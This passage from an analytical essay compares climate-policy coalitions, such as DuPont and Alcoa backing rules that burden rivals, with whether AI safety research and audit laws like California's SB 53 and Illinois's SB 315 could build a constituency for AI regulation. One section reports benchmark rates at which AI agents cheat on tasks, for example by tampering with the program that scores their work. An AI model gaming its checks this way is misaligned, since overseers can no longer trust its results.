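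In *How do Competing Interest Groups Influence Environmental Policy?*, Cheon and Urpelainen (2013) found earlier statistical support for the interest-group effect in 19 industrialised democracies between 1989 and 2007. Renewable electricity grew faster where its producers were politically stronger, but this effect faded where heavy industry was also strong. Technological innovation had no consistent effect. Neither did the Green share of the vote, which is weak evidence against the idea that a greener public fully explains the growth.

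Cheon and Urpelainen compare Britain and the Netherlands. Heavy industry declined much faster in Britain, yet renewable electricity grew faster in the Netherlands. They suggest that the Dutch already had a renewables coalition that could take advantage of its opponents' decline, while Britain's had only recently formed.

Their result on innovation is weak evidence about the cost effect today, because the data end in 2007, before solar prices collapsed. They also measured how much renewable electricity countries generated rather than how strictly those countries regulated polluters.

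Eicke and Weko (2022), in *Does Green Growth Foster Green Policies?*, studied 2010 to 2018, when prices were falling fastest. Their data covered 78 countries, according to RIFS's *Does Industry Drive Politics?* (2022). Countries where wind and solar manufacturing grew later adopted more ambitious renewable energy policies. Growth in research was less strongly associated with later policy, possibly because factories employ more people.

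This is some of the best evidence for the interest-group effect, since panels were getting cheaper for all these countries but only some gained factories. However, a government that planned to build up an industry might also have planned the stronger policies. The outcome is again renewable energy policy, not regulation of polluters.

The two effects may also be linked. Schmid, Sewerin and Schmidt (2019), in *Explaining Advocacy Coalition Change with Policy Feedback*, followed the coalitions in German energy politics from 1983 to 2013 and linked their growth and decline to feedback from technological change caused by earlier policies. If cheaper solar panels attract more installers, who then lobby for solar power, the cost effect works partly through a new interest group.

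*The Decarbonization Bargain* relies less on falling costs or new interest groups. It argues that carmakers, steelmakers and other established companies joined calls for public spending partly because they expected tighter limits on emissions. On this account, the prospect of regulation creates support for subsidies, the reverse of the usual sequence. The paper predicts that these companies will still oppose policies that only penalise pollution, such as carbon pricing, while companies that are already green will support both spending and penalties.

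Targets may not lead policy either. In *Comparing the sequence of climate change mitigation targets and policies*, den Elzen, Dafnomilis and colleagues (2023) found that in most of the major emitters they studied, updated climate pledges allowed more emissions than existing policies were expected to produce.

Recent research has not established how much falling costs and new interest groups each contribute. The review *Policy-driven growth of technologies to accelerate climate action* (2026) still says that designing climate policy requires a better understanding of how policy and technology shape each other.

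### The cases side by side

The last column of the table applies the three-part test (barrier, mechanism and consequence) to rules that impose costs on polluters, not to further subsidies.

| Place | What was supported | Who gained | Who paid | Regulation that followed | Parts of the test met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Wind and solar power | Turbine makers, farmers, panel owners | Electricity customers, later taxpayers | Coal exit law (2020); carbon price on heating and transport fuels (2021) | Barrier and mechanism for the coal exit; barrier only for the fuel price |
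| China | Solar factories, later solar farms | Manufacturers | Local governments, state banks, foreign customers | National ETS (2021) | Unclear |
| California | Efficiency and renewable electricity | Utilities, clean-technology companies and investors | Electricity customers and taxpayers | AB 32 (2006); stricter target (2016) | Barrier and a plausible mechanism |
| European Union | Renewable electricity | Renewables companies, some utilities | Mostly electricity customers | Tighter ETS (2018 and 2023) | Barrier and mechanism; consequence in part |
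| Spain | Solar power | Developers and investors, until the cuts | Electricity customers, partly through debt | National climate law (2021) | Barrier only |
| Ontario | Wind and solar power | Project owners, temporary construction workers | Electricity customers | Cap and trade (2017–2018) | Barrier only |
| Australia | Rooftop solar and large renewable plants | Homeowners, installers, developers | Mostly electricity customers | Carbon price (2012–2014); stricter limits for large emitters (2023) | Barrier only |
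| United States (IRA) | Clean power, factories, electric cars | Manufacturers, developers, car buyers | Federal taxpayers | No new emissions limits from Congress | Barrier only |

Several of these governments regulated electricity more successfully than heating and driving. California dropped a planned cut in petroleum use, the EU postponed its second ETS and Germany agreed to reverse its heating law. All three kept or tightened their rules for the power sector.

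Greater public concern about the environment can't easily explain these differences, because the same voters elected the governments that made both decisions. Falling costs can explain them, because wind and solar power became cheap much sooner than heat pumps and electric cars. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of costs, since the new companies mostly sold electricity, and homeowners and drivers feel the cost of a heating or petrol rule more directly than that of an electricity rule.

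In Spain and Australia, climate policy did not track the size of the solar constituency. Spain passed a climate law after losing most of its solar constituency, while Australia abolished its carbon price despite having a large one. However, Spain also had to follow EU climate rules, and Australian solar power was not yet cheap enough in 2014 to replace coal on a large scale.

On balance, falling costs seem to have done more to make rules for power stations acceptable, while interest groups did more to keep support for clean energy in place. Neither explains very well why Ontario and Australia abolished their carbon prices while California and the EU kept theirs. In Ontario and Australia, a party that had campaigned for repeal won power in a single election. Democrats have controlled California's legislature since its ETS began, and abolishing the European system would require agreement among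 many governments and the European Parliament.

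## Companies that support rules their competitors would find costlier

Most of the companies in the earlier cases supported climate policy because it paid them or created a market for their products. A company can also gain from a rule that raises its own costs if its competitors' costs rise by more. Economists call this strategy "raising rivals' costs." Regulation can therefore win support without a subsidy, including from companies it is meant to restrain.

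If a new rule costs firm A €2 per unit and firm B €6, and the market price rises by €4, A earns €2 more per unit and B earns €2 less. Customers pay €4 more per unit, though they may benefit from the rule in other ways. A gains only if the two firms' compliance costs differ, the price rises by more than A's compliance cost, and competitors cannot avoid the rule, for example by producing abroad.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this strategy pays for a dominant company that competes with many small ones. If the dominant company keeps its output constant, a small increase in its competitors' costs raises the price by about

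k ÷ (1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × η))

Here k is the increase in the small companies' cost of making one more unit, and σ is the dominant company's market share. If the price rises by 1 percent, customers buy ε percent less and the small companies want to supply η percent more. If k is €6, σ is one half, ε is 0.5 and η is 2, the price rises by €4, as in the example. If customers are four times as sensitive to the price (ε = 2), the price rises by only €2 and A breaks even.

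Salop and Scheffman note that this strategy is cheaper than selling at a loss to drive competitors out, because the profits come immediately. A compulsory product standard can exclude competitors while costing the dominant company almost nothing. They were writing about anticompetitive conduct, so they counted higher prices as a harm. An environmental rule may also prevent a larger harm, so A's motive for supporting it does not show whether the rule is good.

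### DuPont and the ozone layer

The best-known case is DuPont, an American company that was then the world's leading maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators, foams and aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research found a significant threat. Meanwhile, it asked for a delay of two or three years and warned of the cost to the economy (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*).

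The United States restricted CFCs in aerosols, but European governments rejected the American approach. American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market and had more factories than they needed. CFC prices barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade. DuPont therefore had good reason to prefer international rules to national ones.

By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several substitutes for CFCs, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Customers would not pay more while CFCs were available, and when the threat of regulation faded in the early 1980s, the company stopped funding the research.

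British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The following June, two DuPont scientists began a review that concluded that growing CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer. In September 1986, DuPont announced its support for international limits. Substitutes were still not ready, but the industry conceded it could develop them within five years. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much as the two main CFCs, and few companies had the expertise to make them. CFCs were also a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so customers had less reason to resist.

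Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production by 2000. DuPont supported the treaty but still maintained that the science justified only a limit on production. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs.

Company officials said science alone drove this 1988 decision, and one told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. A Harvard Business School case study also treats 1988 as the turning point. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company really decided in 1986, when managers already understood what they could earn from substitutes, and that the 1988 announcement only accelerated the plan.

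Profit alone does not explain DuPont's shift, because a ban would have created a market for expensive substitutes in 1980 too, and that year DuPont organised the industry against wider regulation. Nor does concern about the science explain why DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years when American regulators wanted 10. By 1986 the ozone hole had made strict American rules likely, and the evidence fits the view that DuPont came to expect regulation and saw that it could profit from the right kind.

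DuPont's case also differs from the example of A and B because other large chemical companies stood to gain as well. The likely losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, that could not make the substitutes. Even DuPont did less well than it had hoped, because electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of buying its new chemicals, and Congress taxed windfall profits from CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

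Kelsey (2014), in *The Green Spiral*, links the success of international environmental negotiations to feedback between policy and industry, and Kelsey (2021), in *International Ozone Negotiations and the Green Spiral*, examines the ozone case. The later history fits her idea. After the big producers had committed to substitutes, governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1991 DuPont executives urged the American government to move faster. But the threat of regulation started this feedback, and no government had subsidised the substitutes to build support. Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, develop a general theory of how companies move from opposing a regulation to supporting it over several rounds of policymaking.

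### Which companies backed the 2009 climate bill

When the US House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill in 2009, the aluminium company Alcoa was among its most vocal supporters. Hydropower powered nearly 70 percent of Alcoa's smelting operations. Alcoa's competitor Noranda had a single smelter, which depended on a coal-burning utility, and threatened to move to Mexico if the bill became law.

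Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, models such disputes. Two companies offer campaign contributions to a politician, who sets the level of regulation, and the companies then decide how much to produce. A company lobbies for stricter regulation only if its costs would rise by less than half as much as its competitor's. It is less likely to support a rule that doesn't apply to its foreign competitors. The table applies her model to firms A and B, whose costs rise by €2 and €6.

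| Foreign competitors | Price rise | Change in A's margin | Change in B's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €2.67 | +€0.67 | −€3.33 |
| One | €2.00 | €0 | −€4.00 |
| Two | €1.60 | −€0.40 | −€4.40 |

The model also implies that helping the weaker company can lead to weaker regulation. If a government lowers B's cost of complying, B has less reason to oppose the rule, but A gains less from it and so has less reason to support it. Free permits for the dirtiest manufacturers, which the EU used to reduce resistance to its carbon market, could have this effect.

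To test the theory, Kennard started with 8,216 publicly traded American companies in 276 industries. She counted a company as supporting the 2009 bill if it disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. She estimated its competitors' costs from their locations, using either local dependence on coal for electricity or the presence of coal reserves. Missing data reduced the two analyses to 2,722 and 531 companies.

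Companies were more likely to support the bill if more of their competitors were in coal areas. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure of this was associated with an increase of about 70 percent in the probability of support, relative to the average. If 1 percent of companies normally lobbied for the bill, for example, 1.7 percent would do so. A company's own location made little difference. Kennard acknowledges that these are only correlations, and a company's address is a rough guide to its costs. But competitors' locations would probably not matter if companies cared only about their own costs or the climate.

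She also describes an early rule that created support for a stricter one. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest utility, opposed the renewable quota that voters approved in 2004. It then found that the quota was harder on competitors with older gas plants, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a higher quota.

### AI companies and state safety laws

AI developers have also been accused of backing rules to hurt their competitors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Federal pre-emption would override such state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from Donald Trump's budget bill.

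The table gives the positions that the main companies took in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz, often called a16z, is a large venture capital firm.

| Company | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed it before it passed | Welcomed the final version | Opposed the moratorium; wanted a federal transparency standard |
| OpenAI | Did not endorse it; asked California to accept compliance with federal or European commitments instead | Welcomed the final version but preferred a national standard | Requested it |
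| Google | Did not endorse it; belonged to trade groups that criticised it | Did not endorse it | Requested it |
| Meta | Called the final law a positive step | Co-founded an alliance that opposed the bill | Reportedly lobbied for the moratorium |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Criticised it | Opposed it | Supported it |

Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent about $3 million each, according to lobbying disclosures. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, whichever side they took.

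The election spending is easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a network of political committees launched in August 2025, drew much of its money from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the legislators who promote them. A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money went to elections. Meta committed about $65 million to separate committees it set up for state elections.

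The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act as a state legislator. He lost in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October and had $34 million left. The super PAC had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules, so the official records may not show where all the money went.

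In November, the AI committees lost their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

### Whether the laws burden smaller competitors

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and harm start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs acknowledged that SB 53 made some allowance for start-ups but argued that it could still squeeze them out and entrench the biggest companies.

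The size thresholds make this unlikely for most start-ups. SB 53 applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which costs tens of millions of dollars or more. The full duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Developers below that revenue threshold still have to publish some information and report serious incidents. A start-up that builds its product on another company's model is not covered. The RAISE Act originally applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, but the final version adopted the $500 million revenue threshold.

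Large developers could still bear unequal burdens. If compliance cost every covered developer $5 million a year, it would take 1 percent of revenue from a developer earning $500 million and 0.05 percent from one earning $10 billion. However, the same fixed cost would have taken a larger share of revenue from Anthropic than from Google or Meta, because Anthropic earned far less than either when it endorsed SB 53.

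The laws also do not fit the example of A and B very well. Most of the cost comes from writing documents and reporting incidents, so it hardly changes with each extra customer and gives developers little reason to raise prices. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 passed, so their additional costs were probably similar. The laws could still discourage a developer from growing past the threshold, and legislators could lower the threshold later.

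A stricter law would give companies with safer models a larger advantage. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Those companies would have found it easier to comply, but the final version dropped the prohibition.

### Safety results and support for regulation

If companies support regulation because they can comply more cheaply, those with better safety results should be the ones in favour. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, is one imperfect way to check this. One of its measures is how often, on average across 25 scenarios, AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. The table combines the tracker's results with figures from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less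 Than Rivals* (2026).

| Company | Runs in which its agents cheated | Position on regulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% | Welcomed both state laws in their final form; its president funds their opponents |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1%, Opus 5 14.1% | Endorsed SB 53; funds supporters of regulation |
| Google | Gemini 4 models 8.0–19.5%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% | Requested pre-emption |
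| xAI | Grok 4.7 50.9% | Its founder, Elon Musk, backed a stricter California bill in 2024 |

Anthropic does better than Google on this measure and is more supportive of regulation, as the theory predicts. But OpenAI has the lowest rates, and its president paid for the main campaign against state rules. Musk supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Google and OpenAI opposed it, and Anthropic gave it only qualified support. Four companies are too few to establish a pattern either way.

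The scores also vary as much within companies as between them, and the companies took most of these positions before the models existed. The uncertainty is large, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The ranking also changes with the test, and Google's newest models are among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it sells private tests to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. All five leading models cheated in a separate British government test of cyber tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

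A low cheating rate does not make it cheaper to comply with SB 53, because the law sets no limit on cheating. A low rate could help a company if customers compared the safety information that developers publish, or if a later law limited cheating.

Sincere concern could explain Anthropic's position. Its founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 partly over how to develop AI safely, well before anyone proposed these laws. People who fear an AI catastrophe also have good reason to want rules for every developer, because one company's caution cannot prevent another's accident. Anthropic has also accepted some delays for safety. Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing part of their training after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved.

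Self-interest could explain much of the same behaviour. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may pay more for a supplier with a reputation for safety. A law that requires safety frameworks prevents competitors from saving money by abandoning theirs. Slower training may also protect a company from incidents that would frighten its customers.

These explanations imply different responses to a rule that would cost Anthropic more than its competitors. In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warned that fines under an early version of the RAISE Act could endanger smaller companies. This counts against the accusation that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups, since a company with that aim would have little reason to defend them. However, Anthropic gave up nothing by issuing the warning.

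The opponents' motives are just as hard to separate. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in many AI companies that regulation might slow down, but its founders have argued for years that faster technological progress makes people better off. Brockman may want to protect OpenAI, or he may believe that 50 different sets of state rules would do more harm than good.

In September 2026 Amodei, Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all called for outside organisations to evaluate AI developers from the inside. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomed this but asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings. Accepting those conditions would be better evidence of a company's motives than calling for evaluation, because an unfavourable report could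 drive away customers.

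## Whether AI safety research could create support for AI regulation

AI safety research could build an interest group that favors regulation, as subsidies did for clean technology. The research could give rise to companies that evaluate, monitor or secure AI systems. These companies would have more work if governments required developers to hire them, so they might lobby for such rules, much as turbine makers supported Germany's feed-in tariff. Research could also make testing and monitoring cheaper, which would let legislators require them without slowing developers down much.

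Few people have made this argument explicitly. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical side of AI governance, comes close to describing the cost effect. It notes that AI rules often depend on technical solutions that do not exist yet, so developers may be unable to meet some requirements. Better research would then widen the range of rules a government could sensibly pass.

Anthropic made something closer to a sequencing argument in a 2024 statement, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The company expected the law to require outside testing eventually, and wanted industry and governments to try out a testing system first to learn what the law should demand. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for compulsory tests, with dangerous models kept off the market, because, he said, the risks were now "clearly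 here". He did not say that testing had become cheap or that evaluators had become influential, so his change of position only weakly supports the analogy.

### What safety measures cost developers

A safety measure can cost a developer money, delay a release or make the product worse, for example by causing it to refuse harmless requests. Few figures on these effects are public, and most come from the developers. One of the clearer examples is a set of filters that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with weapons. In 2025 the company reported that the filters added about 24 percent to the computing needed to run a model. By January 2026 it had a version that added about 1 percent. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the cost of a rule requiring such filters would fall from about $240 million a year to about $10 million.

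No American state has passed such a rule. The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and let developers choose their technical methods. The safety frameworks these laws require were already common practice among the largest developers. But better methods could become binding under Illinois's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and a cheap filter that every leading developer used would presumably count as one.

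The European Union offers stronger evidence, but in the opposite direction. Its AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. In its consultation on the Act, the European Commission heard that standards and compliance tools were missing and that governments were late in appointing the bodies that check products (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A draft amendment from the Council of the EU (2026) also refers to the delay in standards meant to give companies "technical solutions". In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

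A lack of ready methods can therefore delay a rule that legislators have already passed. Faster research might not have prevented the delay, because committees write the standards and can be slow even where the science is settled. Many companies wanted the duties postponed anyway, and the missing standards gave them a respectable reason to ask.

Research may matter more for audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they can rule out the possibility that it has deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues think the two upper levels are not yet feasible, so a legislature that wanted the strictest kind of audit today would have nobody to carry it out. The paper calls on governments, charities and AI companies to fund the research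 that would make these levels feasible. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to cost more at higher levels and automation to reduce some of the costs, but they give no figures.

### Who would gain from compulsory testing

The best figures on the AI assurance industry come from Britain, where the government estimates that 524 companies sell AI assurance, which means checking AI systems or showing others that they are trustworthy. Only 84 of these companies specialise in it, although an earlier government study found just 17, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes. The table compares the industry with cyber security, using the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026), and with the whole AI sector, using National Technology News' *UK government launches AI assurance roadmap*. Value added is roughly companies' sales minus their spending on supplies.

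| UK sector | Staff | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| AI assurance | 12,572 | £1.0 billion |
| Cyber security | 69,600 | £9.1 billion |
| AI as a whole | About 86,000 | £11.8 billion |

AI assurance has about one job for every seven in the AI sector and less than a tenth as much value added, and some companies probably appear in both counts. These numbers also overstate the constituency for regulating frontier models, because much of the work is checking ordinary business software and most of the 524 companies also sell other things.

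The closest thing to green industrial policy in AI is the British government's support for an AI assurance industry. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, DSIT, the country's technology ministry, promises to support a new AI assurance profession. techUK, a trade association, thinks the market could reach nearly £19 billion by 2035 under the right conditions, but adds that the field still has no professional body to uphold standards.

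Security companies are bigger but have less at stake in AI regulation. The UK government's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* counts 93 companies that specialise in software security, with about 7,960 people in security jobs. Banks and hospitals will buy their services whether or not AI is regulated. A rule requiring developers to protect their models from theft would bring them some extra customers, though the largest developers can do much of that work themselves.

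The organisations that test frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, have the most to gain from regulation, but they need developers to give them access to unreleased models and internal documents. Brundage and colleagues report that participation is voluntary, that only a few developers take part, and that evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. An evaluator that campaigned loudly for strict rules might lose access to the next model.

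Some AI evaluators have publicly argued for audits. Contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include people from the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, as well as from the AI Underwriting Company and the product-testing company UL Solutions. The paper recommends that governments require audits of the AI they buy. Most contributors did not have to endorse every claim, so the paper is not the same as a lobbying position.

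There is less evidence from California. In July 2026 the state assembly was considering SB 813, a bill to create official standards for AI auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Eticas, which audits algorithms, among the bill's supporters, but not METR, Apollo Research or Transluce. Most of the other supporters were advocacy groups and charities. American charities face legal limits on lobbying, which may be one reason those three evaluators were not listed.

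Europe has a much more recognisable lobby, which includes TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies best known for inspecting cars and machinery. Its *Stellungnahme zu AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023) asked the EU to require independent certification of every high-risk AI system, which would have given its members a lot of work. The association also registered with the German parliament to lobby on the 2026 amendment, and the Lobbyregister's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) says this work presents the testing bodies' point of view. In a joint letter, TÜV-Verband, the testing company DEKRA and campaign groups including AlgorithmWatch urged politicians to keep one set of AI rules for all sectors.

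The testing companies have not got everything they wanted. BSI, a British certification body, warns that the amendment stops outside assessors from examining the training data of some high-risk products. Still, this is the best example so far of an interest group lobbying for compulsory AI testing. AI safety research did little to create this interest group, since these companies had made their living from compulsory inspections for generations. The useful allies in the EU's carbon market were also mostly old companies that had entered a new business.

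Insurers are the other group that might support AI regulation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for compulsory insurance of frontier developers. One developer's carelessness could destroy public trust in all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power. Because competitors bear most of this risk, each developer is tempted to save money on safety. If insurance were compulsory, the insurer could set common standards, and the paper suggests that the AI industry might become more profitable as a result. But insurers do not seem eager for the business. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude harm caused by AI from their policies and that others have asked regulators for permission to do so, requests they want governments to decide on. An insurer that wants to avoid these risks has no reason to campaign for a law that would make developers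 buy cover.

### Illinois requires the audits first

A 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the delay would give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to meet the demand. The advocacy group Encode and its allies supported this version (Encode, 2025). Legislators then removed the audit requirement to reduce opposition, according to the committee's later analysis. New York also dropped a similar requirement from its RAISE Act.

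Illinois kept an independent audit requirement in SB 315, which passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. From January 2028, a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the law's safety requirements, including that it follow its own framework. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report.

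Illinois's audit requirement for AI developers reverses the usual sequence, because the rule comes first and creates customers for auditors. The trade group NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) said the requirement was impossible to meet because there were no recognised standards or certified auditors for frontier models, and objected that developers could face penalties of up to $3 million. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column in an accounting publication, praised the law but agreed that it relies on a profession that does not exist. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) replied that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and that the law will encourage people to enter the field.

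The young industry did help the law by answering an objection, whether or not the auditors lobbied. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the house, told Capitol News Illinois that legislators were comfortable keeping the audits because small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. In the framework of Pahle and colleagues, the industry's early growth had relaxed an institutional barrier. However, California and New York gave way to the objection even though the same kinds of firm were available to them. OpenAI and Anthropic, both likely clients of the auditors, endorsed SB 315, and their support may have mattered more than the number of auditors.

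The new market will be small at first. If ten developers qualify and each pays $2 million a year, the auditors would share $20 million, less than Meta alone spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Losing one of so few clients would also hurt an auditor, and an auditor that writes a harsh report may not get the next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a handful of large customers.

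The audits are also fairly easy to pass, because the law lets developers write their own frameworks. *Show Your Work* observes that some existing frameworks make promises too vague to check, such as that the company "may" consult outside experts. Auditors will want the law to survive and would probably welcome similar laws elsewhere, but it is less clear that they will press for stricter standards. More demanding audits take more hours and earn higher fees, whereas a limit on what a model may do brings an auditor little extra income.

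California, by contrast, has since chosen a voluntary approach. According to BSA, a software trade association, an August 2026 amendment to SB 813 removed the proposed standards commission and confirmed that developers do not have to undergo audits. BSA still considered the bill premature. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the final law as a voluntary framework for organisations that verify AI systems. A companion law sets up a state register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. California is therefore organising an auditing industry, and Illinois's audit requirement gives that industry customers.

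### Who keeps the benefit of better safety methods

Solar companies gain when coal plants close. Most AI safety methods don't compete in this way with the models regulators want to restrain, because developers build the methods into those models. If researchers find a better way to stop a model from cheating on its tasks, the developer has a more reliable product to sell. The improvement doesn't create a new company whose income depends on a stricter law, and the developer can use it to argue that such a law is unnecessary.

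Publishing a safety method lets competitors copy it, which lowers everyone's cost of complying with a future rule. But it also removes the advantage that might have led the safest developer to support the rule in order to burden its rivals. Lower compliance costs may therefore come with less industry support, whereas falling solar panel prices enlarged the group with an interest in solar policy by bringing in more installers.

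Independent auditing partly avoids this problem. Although a developer can build its own monitoring system, outsiders won't be satisfied if it audits itself, so it has to pay another organisation to do the audit. The pollution-control industry is a closer comparison than solar power. Companies that make catalytic converters sell a part for petrol cars, and their US trade association has supported tighter exhaust standards for decades.

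The comparison also suggests a limit to auditors' support for regulation. A maker of catalytic converters wants cleaner petrol cars but doesn't want electric cars to replace them. Similarly, an auditor needs AI developers to keep releasing models. It might strongly support compulsory testing but oppose a law that stopped developers from building the most dangerous systems, because it would then have no such systems to audit. The way auditors are funded could change their interests somewhat. Anthropic's 2026 policy proposals include government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would make them less afraid of any one developer and more dependent on the law that raised the money.

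Monitoring tools also lack the committed-capital effect of a wind farm, which costs little to run once it is built. Like carbon capture equipment, they cost money every day they run, because they use computing power and slow the product a little. A developer could switch them off soon after a legislature repealed the requirement.

### Reassurance, alarm and the time available

Safety research could even weaken the demand for regulation. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports a concern that voluntary cooperation between companies and the government institutes that test their models may reduce the appetite for effective rules. BSA made this kind of argument against SB 813, saying that other measures, including companies' own programmes, could promote responsible AI without the problems that outside audits cause. BSA's conclusion may be reasonable if safety methods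 work well and developers adopt them voluntarily, but it is dangerous if the methods work only on today's models.

Whether AI safety research builds support for regulation depends largely on the kind of research. Better filters reassure people, but better tests may alarm them, since AI evaluators regularly publish findings about what models can do and how they misbehave. Cheap solar panels didn't provide new evidence that climate change was dangerous. McNerney mentioned new warnings about the threat from powerful AI systems when the governor signed his bill. Research that exposes problems could therefore raise public support for rules (B in the earlier invented example) without creating an industry.

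In other industries, safety regulation mostly came after a disaster. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States began requiring drug companies to get approval before selling new medicines only after a toxic one killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation was a partial exception. Its leaders backed federal certification in 1926 because they thought people would not fly in large numbers until flying was safer. AI developers that sell to cautious customers such as hospitals and banks may come to support regulation for a similar reason, but this would not create a new constituency, since the support would come from the regulated companies themselves.

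A coalition for AI regulation could also form too slowly. Carbon prices came an average of 5 to 18 years after a country's other climate policies, but Brundage and colleagues write that many experts expect AI to outperform people at most tasks in the coming years. They add that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as developers change their systems. A coalition that took until 2040 to form would be too late to influence how companies build AI that outperforms people at most tasks.

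AI politics can also move much faster than energy politics did. The number of specialised assurance companies in Britain grew almost fivefold in about two years. Illinois legislators filed the first amendment to SB 315 on 11 May 2026 and passed the bill on 29 May. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress released a draft bill under which frontier developers would have to hire licensed auditors twice a year. These legislators all acted before auditors had become powerful. If the audits survive, the first test of the interest-group effect will come after 2028, when audit firms will have contracts to lose and the law's opponents may try to repeal it.
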